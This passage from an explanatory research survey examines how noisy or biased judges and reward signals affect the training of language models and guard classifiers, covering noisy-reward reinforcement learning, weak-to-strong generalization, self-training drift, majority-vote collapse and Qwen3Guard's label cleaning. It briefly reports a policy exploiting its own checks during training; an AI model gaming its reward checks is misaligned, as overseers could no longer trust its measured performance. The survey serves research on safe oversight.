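Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. Training with a judge slightly worse than chance (J = −0.1) wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. But the runs were too short to show whether a model trained with a better-than-chance but imperfect judge would eventually catch up with one trained on perfect rewards. At J = 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with perfect rewards.

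Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for a randomly chosen share of maths questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned a 1 and every right answer a 0. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and again used no KL penalty. With correct rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. It peaked at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, but training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

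Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on short Python problems, with a fresh random draw each time a problem came up. Their main model was Qwen3 8B, which they scored by the average share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 held-out problems, with a deduction for replies without a code block. They averaged two scores from late in training instead of taking each run's highest score, which could be high by chance.

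| Share of groups flipped | J | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The losses are small up to 30%, though the estimates are rough. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The two teams disagree about which flips do more damage. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping individual replies to have little effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues tried both at a rate of 10% and found that flipping individual replies did more damage. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 with no flips, 0.891 with whole questions flipped, and 0.864 with individual replies flipped. Plesner's team had only two runs with individual flips, but a second model, GLM4 9B, showed the same pattern.

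A possible explanation comes from the formula for the advantage gap. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the average gap is J times the error-free gap. Flipping individual replies also increases the standard deviation when most replies are good, which shrinks the gap further. At p = 0.1, the error-free gap is 3.33. Flipping 10% of groups reduces it to 2.67, and flipping 10% of individual replies reduces it to 2.08. A judge that errs on individual replies may therefore slow learning more than the experiments with whole groups suggest.

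Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with model judges that predicted whether each program would pass them. The policy reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, well below the 0.817 it reached with 40% of groups flipped. Each judge had a single run, and the experiment doesn't show which of the smaller judge's mistakes lowered the score. But the policy's score on the unit tests fell as the smaller judge's rewards rose, which would be unexpected if its errors were random.

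All of these experiments used maths and code rather than refusal behaviour, because a program can check the answers. This let the researchers control the errors exactly.

### When the endpoint moves

The claim that errors leave the endpoint alone holds only without a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model. Write L(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)), p_start for the starting model's share of bad replies and κ for the strength of the penalty. Rad and colleagues then get:

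dp/dt = −η(J/σ(p))p²(1 − p)² − κp(1 − p)(L(p) − L(p_start))

The policy now settles where the two terms balance, and more training doesn't move it from there. A lower J weakens the pull of the rewards, so the balance point lies closer to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a bad reply half the time and κ is one-twentieth of η. The share of bad replies then settles at 3.1% with a perfect judge, 4.9% with a judge that has β = 0.05 and no false accepts, and 6.4% with the running example's judge.

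El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved a similar result. With a fixed penalty and J between 0 and 1, however long training lasts, the policy ends up better than the starting model but strictly worse than it would with correct rewards. In their experiments, they trained each model for a fixed amount with a KL penalty and flipped individual rewards at random. The losses varied widely between models. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.4, Qwen3-4B scored 24.87% on a maths benchmark, against 52.24% with correct rewards, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points.

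Part of these losses may come from the experimental set-up. Gupta and Joshi point out that the experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy, and that restoring it in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

A developer who knows the error rates can recover some of the loss, but the correction used for guard classifiers has to be changed for GRPO. That correction, from Natarajan and colleagues, replaces each reward r with (r − α)/J. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had. They tested this with two real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from a sample with known answers. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on school maths problems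 rose from 76.47% to 79.12% with one and from 72.37% to 75.18% with the other. A version of GRPO that skips the division preserves the original correction, and the largest gain with that version was 6.7 points.

Even without a penalty, slower learning leaves a developer with a worse policy if a fixed training budget means stopping after the same number of steps as before. The theory implies only that more steps would help.

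Some models also break down while J is still well above zero. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, J was 0.4, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 fell to zero. They attribute this to weak reasoning ability, since the model also did poorly with correct rewards. The weakness isn't common to all Llama models, because in El Mansouri and colleagues' tests a Llama model was the one barely affected. J alone doesn't predict the damage, so a developer would have to test the particular model and training set-up.

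### False accepts cost more at the same J

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, two judges both had J = 0.3, but the one that failed 70% of correct programs trained the model to 16.0%, while the one that passed 70% of wrong programs trained it to only 14.6%. They link this gap to how fast p falls late in training, but their own formulas imply the opposite, since false rejects slow the last stage.

The start of training gives a better explanation. About 87% of the model's programs were wrong at first (p = 0.87). The judge with only false rejects then passes about 4% of replies, all of them correct, so the standard deviation is small and the advantage gap is about 1.56. The judge with only false accepts passes about 74% of replies, most of them wrong, and the gap is 0.68. In very large groups, learning would start 2.3 times as fast with the first judge. In groups of eight, it would start only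 about 1.25 times as fast, because many of the first judge's groups contain no passes and don't change the policy.

If this explanation is right, which error slows learning more depends on how good the policy already is. False accepts slow it more when the policy usually gives bad replies to a kind of prompt, and false rejects slow it more when bad replies are rare. Many chatbots already refuse most plainly harmful requests, so for random errors at the same J, false rejects might slow their safety training more than false accepts do. None of these studies tested that prediction. Plesner and colleagues did try 25 combinations of α and β, but they applied each kind of error to whole groups, and in that design swapping the two rates leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

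### The dispute over random rewards

The theory predicts no learning if J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an apparent exception, in which random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

Researchers have proposed three explanations, but the question is still open. One is that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model saw the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that strong models gain from such training whatever the reward. Some models outside the Qwen family have shown gains too.

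The dispute weakens some of the evidence for tolerance to noise. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First, I need to" and never checked its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21% before declining. That peak was less than two points below the one reached with 40% of rewards flipped. So most of the rise from 5% to 72% didn't require accurate verdicts, and is weak evidence of how well training averages out wrong ones. The Python experiments are better evidence, because accuracy there either barely moved or collapsed when J reached zero.

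### An average J can hide a reversal

The equation for p applies to each prompt separately, and J can differ between prompts. Suppose the judge has α = β = 0.1 on 95% of prompts, so J is 0.8. On the other 5%, perhaps those in a language it handles poorly, it has α = 0.9 and β = 0.4, so it passes 90% of bad replies but only 60% of good ones, and J is −0.3. Training then makes bad replies to those prompts more likely, even though the average J is still high, at 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−0.3) = 0.745.

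Suppose also that the policy starts with 30% bad replies on every prompt. If training continued indefinitely without a KL penalty, the share would fall to zero for the large group and rise to 100% for the small one. Over all prompts it would drop from 30% to 5%, so the developer would see a large improvement while the policy became completely unsafe in one language. At first, the share in the small group would rise at only about 0.4 times the speed at which it fell in the large group, so a short run might show little sign of the problem.

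A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one group can carry over to another. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, J was −1 on 40% of the questions, yet the policy improved on the benchmark as a whole. The questions with flipped rewards shared no feature that the policy could have used to treat them differently, so the correct rewards on the other 60% outweighed the flipped ones. If the flipped questions shared a language or topic, the policy could learn one behaviour for them and another for the rest.

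The flips in these experiments also differed from most real errors, which recur whenever the same case comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026) make this objection to Lv and colleagues' work in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes through maths problems whose answer keys were the model's own wrong answers. With a wrong key, every correct reply fails, so β is 1 for that question. Any reply that repeats the wrong answer passes, so J is −α, which is negative whenever the policy makes that mistake.

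The researchers first had to remove 16.4% of an earlier dataset of supposedly wrong answer keys, because those keys were correct. When the model trained on the remaining keys, all of them wrong, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys, and about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With half the keys wrong, accuracy was more than 3 points lower than with correct keys, and none of the improved algorithms they tried did noticeably better than plain GRPO. One of these algorithms corrects for known error rates and assumes that errors are random.

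Zhu and Kang found similar damage from mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 questions from a public dataset for translating plain English into database queries and corrected the answers to 372. Five models trained on the original answers were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

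## The case that a student can outgrow its teacher's mistakes

If a judge mislabels most texts of a certain kind, a guard that learns about that kind only from those labels will get it wrong too. But a guard rarely learns about one kind of text in isolation. If it has to treat similar texts alike, correct labels on other, similar texts can override the wrong ones, even when the judge's mistakes follow a pattern.

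Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that standard noise models don't account for this effect. Those models treat mistakes as random, but a fixed judge makes the same ones every time. Lang and colleagues instead look at how many correctly labelled texts are close to the mislabelled ones.

### How correct neighbours outvote mistakes

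The idea comes from self-training, in which a model learns from pseudo-labels that an earlier model produced. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two examples neighbours if small alterations to each can produce the same result. For text, an alteration might be a paraphrase. Write P_i(V) for the share of class i (harmful texts, say) that a set V makes up, and N(V) for V together with all its neighbours. The class has (a, c)-expansion if, for every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a:

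P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P_i(V), 1}

Every small set has a neighbourhood that is at least c times its size or fills the whole class. If V is the set of texts that the judge mislabels and c = 5, the correctly labelled neighbours of V outnumber the texts in V by at least four to one.

The student is trained to match the judge's labels and to give similar texts the same label. Suppose 100 harmful texts form a ring in which each text resembles the two on either side of it, and the judge labels 20 of them safe. The student receives a one-point penalty for each label that differs from the judge's and for each pair of similar texts it labels differently.

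If the mistakes fall on every fifth text, copying one adds four penalty points, because the student then labels that text differently from all four of its neighbours. Correcting it adds one point, so the student corrects all 20. If the mistakes form a solid block, copying the whole block adds six points, because only six pairs of similar texts have one text inside the block and one outside. Correcting the block would add 20 points, so the student copies it.

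| | Scattered mistakes | Solid block |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the judge misses | 20 | 20 |
| Those texts plus their neighbours | 100 | 24 |
| Expansion factor | 5 | 1.2 |
| Cost of copying the mistakes | 80 | 6 |
| Cost of correcting them | 20 | 20 |
| Texts the student misses | 0 | 20 |

With these penalties, the student corrects a run of up to five missed texts and copies a run of seven or more. A heavier penalty for inconsistency would let it correct longer runs, but would also make it more likely to ignore real boundaries between harmful and harmless texts.

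The guarantee from Wei and colleagues requires the judge to mislabel less than a third of every class, and c to be above 3. The student that best meets the two aims then satisfies:

student's error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) × judge's error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ

Here μ is the share of texts whose correct label a small alteration could change. The guarantee is strongest for judges that are already accurate, because c can't exceed 1 divided by the judge's highest error rate in any class. The running example's judge misses 30% of harmful texts, so c is at most 3.33, and even with μ = 0 the guaranteed reduction in mistakes is at most 14%. For a judge that mislabels at most 10% of each class, the guaranteed reduction can be as high as 78%.

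In safety data, μ may also be large if "similar" means "similarly worded". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training data in which a question about making a bomb is paired with one about making a cake, so that the guard doesn't learn to associate harm with phrasing. Neighbours can help correct the teacher's mistakes only if the student already groups texts by meaning.

Lang and colleagues relax the theory in two ways. Their student needs to give most neighbours the same label, rather than all of them, and expansion only has to hold for sets of texts that this type of student could produce. Write "good" for the correctly labelled texts in a class and "bad" for the mislabelled ones. For every such set U of good texts that makes up more than a share q of them, the condition is:

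P(N(U) | bad) > c × P(U | good)

They tested this on film reviews, using a crude teacher that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a simple classifier built on a pre-trained model of sentence meaning. The teacher mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews that contained these words, while the student got only 4% wrong in the worst of five runs. But on positive reviews, the teacher mislabelled 33% and the student got 35% wrong. Estimated expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the student corrected its teacher's mistakes where the theory predicted it would.

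A student classifier whose only input is which words occur would have learned nothing new from the same labels, because it could reproduce the teacher exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this effect its name and showed it in large language models. Their concern was that people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In their experiments at OpenAI, a small model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best result it could reach (the ceiling). Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

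PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student that perfectly imitates its teacher and 1 for a student that does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. In one image-recognition test, the teacher was 56.6% accurate, the student was 60.7% accurate, and the same student trained on correct labels was 63.7% accurate, which gives a PGR of about 0.58.

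Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between their teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they could reach when trained on correct labels. But when the task was training reward models for ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This test is the closest to safeguard training because a reward model is itself a judge.

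The students also copied mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they repeated some errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones.

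Several follow-up tests kept the error rate fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. Students learned to ignore random flips. When the researchers flipped the labels on the longest texts instead, students learned that mistake much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. In an extreme test, every prompt included the teacher's answer, so the student could simply copy it, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

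Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's label. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. When the teacher was trivially easy to copy, the method recovered only about 5% of the gap on average.

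Discarding doubtful labels can also harm the student. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report that filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then does worse on hard questions. A safeguard's developer could face the same problem, since the texts a judge gets wrong are probably harder than average.

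### Which mistakes a student copies

Research since 2025 has tried to predict which errors pass from teacher to student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simplified student that learns the closest match to its labels within a fixed linear model. Split the teacher's average squared error into T, the part that the student's model can represent, and U, the part that it can't. Let F be the error the student would have even with correct labels. Then:

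teacher's error = T + U

student's error = T + F

The student beats its teacher exactly when U is larger than F. In one example from *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the largest part of the teachers' error. The paper therefore warns against choosing teachers by accuracy alone.

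*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. A student may appear to fit all of its teacher's errors during training, but only the errors that match its main ways of representing the data hurt its performance on new examples. More capable students have a smaller F, but they can also represent more of the teacher's errors, so greater capability could help or hurt.

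*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks in which the student is a wider version of the teacher. For some targets, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. That is the fastest improvement possible in this setting, and in other cases the student gains less or nothing.

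Students can't filter out some mistakes, however. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, a student removes much of its teacher's noise but can't make up for what the teacher is unable to represent. To match the teacher's labels, the student discards what it could have learned about those things. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which tested hundreds of language-model checkpoints, a student can overcome a weak teacher's systematic bias only after pre-training.

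Patterned mistakes also depend on the mix of training texts. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers a teacher trained on data with a small minority group, such as photographs of cows away from their usual pastures. In its theory, the student always improves on the teacher, given enough labels, if the group makes up the same share of the teacher's data and the student's. If the shares differ, the student may not improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

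This could affect a developer who learns that a judge is weak in, say, Swahili and adds many more Swahili texts for it to label. The larger share of Swahili might make it harder for the student to correct the judge's mistakes. In image tests by Liu, Dong and Lei, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved it.

Most guard classifiers are smaller than the judge that trains them, whereas Burns and colleagues studied students stronger than their teachers. Liu, Dong and Lei cite earlier studies which found that distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student can reduce accuracy on minority groups. The encouraging results for strong students may therefore not apply to a small guard.

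### When the student already makes the mistake

The training method matters too. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades each token (a word or part of a word). In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made teachers end a list one item early about 20% of the time, a mistake their students almost never made. They then compared two ways of training the student to match the teacher, forward KL and reverse KL.

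Let p be the student's chance of making the mistake at a given point and q the teacher's. With L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) as before and learning rate η, L(p) changes at roughly these rates:

- forward KL: 2η(q − p)
- reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)(L(q) − L(p))

Forward and reverse KL both push p towards q, but the push from reverse KL includes a factor of p, so it barely changes behaviour that the student rarely shows. At q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the push is about 0.4η with forward KL and 0.008η with reverse KL. After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised them by less than 0.05 percentage points.

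Reverse KL delayed the mistake but didn't always prevent it. When training ran five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students adopted it. Qwen3 students that initially made the mistake in as few as 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. Ending a list early is not a safety failure, but if safety errors spread in the same way, a chatbot that already gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries could learn to give them more often from a teacher that does. The usual test, in which a model always picks its most likely next token, missed the inherited mistake in Qwen3 students, and Li and colleagues recommend also testing randomly sampled answers.

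A student can also make confident mistakes of its own. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained strong models on weak models' labels for two datasets of human preferences about safe and helpful replies. They looked for cases where the strong model confidently preferred the wrong reply while the weak model was nearly undecided. These cases were most closely associated with how much the strong model's scores varied. A developer who checks only the judge's confident mistakes would miss these failures.

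### How Qwen3Guard's developers cleaned their labels

The Qwen team applied related ideas to a real guard classifier. Its training set had more than 1.19 million prompts and replies, some with human labels. The team labelled the rest by combining its own models' votes, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined labels scored an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled validation data.

The team then relabelled the data in two rounds. In the first, it split the training set into two halves and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples shifts the boundary between the two labels, so one model in each pair was stricter. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen. Where the strict and loose models disagreed, the team gave the text a third label, "controversial", meaning that whether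 it is harmful may depend on the context or the rulebook.

For the second round, the team split the data again and used models trained on one half to improve the labels of the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. A model that has never seen a half's labels can't have memorized their individual mistakes, so it can correct scattered errors as the theory describes.

The team measured how the second round affected the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The guard treats controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

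| | Average F1 gain, strict mode | Average F1 gain, loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | +0.47 | +1.10 |
| Replies | +0.50 | +0.76 |

These gains are small. In strict mode, the gain in F1 score for prompts comes from one benchmark, ToxicChat, where the score rose by 3.3 points. The changes on the other six benchmarks cancel out. In loose mode, the score rose on all seven. The team attributes the gains to the removal of labelling errors, but doesn't report how many labels changed or how often the new ones were right.

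The "controversial" class made a bigger difference on some tests, raising the best score on ToxicChat from 71.1 to 80.9 and on OpenAI's moderation benchmark from 70.2 to 80.2, both in loose mode. Those two benchmarks have unusually permissive rules, so much of the gain probably comes from matching those rules rather than correcting wrong verdicts.

### Mistakes that the labellers share

Splitting the data doesn't remove a mistake that appears in both halves. In the earlier example of ten kinds of harmful text, the judge misses 75% of the tenth kind, so an ideal model trained on one half would label all texts of that kind safe. Relabelling the other half with this model would lower the overall share of missed texts, but it would raise the share for the tenth kind from 75% to 100%, erasing the correct labels that were the only sign of the mistake in the data.

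A pre-trained teacher such as Qwen3-32B could do better than this ideal model, because it has its own knowledge of what is harmful. But the voters, the relabelling teacher and the finished guard all come from the Qwen family. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the student gains more when it represents texts differently from its teacher, and models from one family may represent them in much the same way. The "controversial" label wouldn't help with a shared mistake, since it marks only texts on which the strict and loose models disagree. The human validation labels give some protection, but an F1 score above 0.9 is possible even if every voter gets a rare kind of text wrong.

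Li and Cai show why more unlabelled text wouldn't expose such a mistake. Each teacher's score is the correct score plus an error, so g₁ = f + e₁ and g₂ = f + e₂. The difference between the teachers' scores is e₁ − e₂, so any error they share cancels out. Two different sets of correct answers can therefore produce the same observations. Li and Cai construct two such cases, where a student improves on its teacher in one and does worse in the other, and no method can distinguish the cases without some correct labels.

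A developer can use correct labels to work out how much weight to give each teacher. The number of labels needed depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student. But the weights must add up to one, so if all the teachers share an error, even the best mixture keeps all of it. Removing that error requires labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistake, unless the student happens to be unable to represent the error.

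## The case that mistakes compound when a system learns from its own output

When a student model copies a mistake from a separate teacher, it does so once. If the student then labels the next round of training data, its labels repeat the mistake, and each round can strengthen it.

Researchers in language processing ran into this problem long before large language models. In 1995, David Yarowsky trained a program to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words such as "plant" (a living thing or a factory). The program started with a few labelled examples of each sense, labelled the cases it was most confident about, added them to its training data and repeated this. The procedure, called bootstrapping, worked well because the surrounding words usually reveal the sense. A word also rarely changes sense within one document, which helped the program correct some early errors.

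Later programs used bootstrapping to collect lists of related words, and often began collecting the wrong kind of word. A program collecting women's names might add "Rose" and "Lily", search for more words that appear in the same contexts, and soon add "tulip". Researchers named this semantic drift.

### Confirmation bias

Neural networks that train on their own predicted labels, called pseudo-labels, can reinforce their own mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) took the term from earlier papers and measured the effect in image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Their network first trained on a few true labels, then predicted labels for the remaining images and trained on the full set, updating its predictions after each pass through the data. Training on a wrong prediction made the network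 more confident in it, which strengthened the wrong label for the next pass, and a network that keeps repeating this cycle eventually resists correction.

The danger is greatest when true labels are scarce. With 500 true labels among tens of thousands of images, a training batch of 100 images contains about one true label. Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, which discourages extreme confidence. The second puts at least 16 images with true labels in every batch. The table shows the share of validation images the network misclassified on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

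| Training method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

A network trained on the 500 true labels alone, with extra safeguards against overfitting, got 43.64% of test images wrong. Plain self-training may therefore have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images, though the comparison is rough because the test images differ from the validation images.

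The second remedy adds no new information because it only repeats the same 500 labels more often. Too much repetition does harm, and the error rose to 19.40% with 64 true labels per batch. The remedies' success also depended on the network, since a different design with both remedies still got 29.50% wrong until the researchers added further safeguards. The classes were also equally common, so each had its share of true labels, whereas a rare kind of harmful text might have none.

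An invented loop illustrates why the starting point matters so much. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct label for some text, and suppose each round of self-training changes it to:

p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

This is the rule for combining two independent sources that both give a probability of p. A model's output is not independent of the model, so the loop counts the same evidence twice.

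| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Mistakes also get harder to reverse. At the start, one independent verdict from a source that is right more than 55% of the time would lift the first model's p above one half. After three rounds, the source would have to be right more than 83% of the time.

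As in the earlier examples, a rising average score could hide a decline on a small group of texts, though similar texts with correct labels may prevent this for some of them.

### Letting the student's results correct the teacher

Arazo and colleagues' remedies make the network less sure of its pseudo-labels, but don't check whether those labels are helping. Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, added that check. Their method repeats two steps:

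1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images, and the student takes one training step on those labels.
2. The student's performance on a batch with true labels becomes the teacher's reward, so the teacher learns to produce labels that help the student.

One experiment compared ordinary pseudo-labelling with a new method on 2,000 points in two crescent-shaped clusters, with only three true labels per cluster. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling started with a bad classifier and ended up misclassifying half the points, including some of the six labelled ones. The new method separated the clusters, because the student's errors on the labelled points showed that the teacher's labels were wrong.

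It also worked on real photographs. With true labels for a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, accuracy reached 73.89%, compared with 68.07% for a method that was also part of the teacher's training. With all of ImageNet's labels and a much larger unlabelled collection, accuracy reached 90.2%, a record at the time.

For a guard classifier, the equivalent would be to adjust the judge based on how well the guard performs on expert-labelled texts. But if those texts leave out a kind of example the judge gets wrong, the guard's score won't reveal the mistake.

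### Rewarding the majority answer

Language models can learn from their own answers in a similar way. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. They then trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding answers that matched the most common one, so the model acted as its own judge.

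Learning from its own output, without any correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Gupta and Joshi warn that the model may have seen these problems in its original training, but other models improved too.

At the start of that run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the difference a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly receive a reward of 0. When the majority answer is right, all the rewards are correct, so a 92% average implies that about 87% were correct on the other questions.

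Training can promote a wrong answer to a question even when most of the rewards are right. When the majority answer is wrong, every correct reply fails and some wrong ones pass, so J is negative, as it was with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys. If 16.6% of replies give the wrong majority answer, GRPO assigns each of them an advantage of about +2.24 and every other reply, including the correct ones, about −0.45.

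The model may have improved anyway because what it learned from correctly labelled questions carried over to others. Its majority answers also got better as it trained, though they were rarely right more than half the time. Reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied what happens over longer runs. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and κ the strength of the KL penalty. If training fully optimised the policy for the current rewards, p would become:

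p × e^(1/κ) / (p × e^(1/κ) + 1 − p)

The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/κ), whether or not it is correct. An actual training step moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues proved that p approaches 1 if the same answer stays in the majority and each step makes some progress. They then trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time. The majority answers started with 6.6% to 15.1% of the replies, and each had more than 98% after 50 steps. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same process with a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote grows each round.

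Lucky hits disappear once nearly all replies agree, because few scattered wrong answers are left to correctly receive a reward of 0. The share of correct rewards therefore falls towards the share of majority answers that are correct.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true answers, but then accuracy fell while the measured reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, training collapsed by around 1,000 steps.

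Training collapsed sooner when more answers were put to the vote. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with 8. He et al. suggest that a larger vote strengthens the majority signal and so speeds up convergence. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Using true labels for some questions can prevent collapse.

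Training runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model still improved on other maths benchmarks. The researchers suspect that the model learns a few isolated wrong answers from a small set without its general behaviour changing much.

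A model can improve overall while its existing mistakes become permanent. When He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using its confidence as the reward, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a similar loss under majority voting, where the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Across three models, the correct answer was lost on 21.6% of problems and newly learned on only 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

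All of these experiments used maths problems. A guard that votes on whether a text is safe or harmful would have no lucky hits, because there is only one wrong answer. If the majority verdict is wrong, training rewards every wrong vote and no right ones.

A model may do better if it checks its answers instead of counting them. He and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution. Reward accuracy dipped at around 200 steps, as the policy began to exploit its own checks, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. But judging whether a reply is harmful may not be that much easier than writing a harmless one.

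### The goblins in ChatGPT

Feedback through reused output has also affected ChatGPT, a widely used commercial system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit that spread through several versions of the underlying model. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI noticed the increases because users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include both words in a check of its verbal habits. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

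Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, especially in replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. Those replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per reply as the rest.

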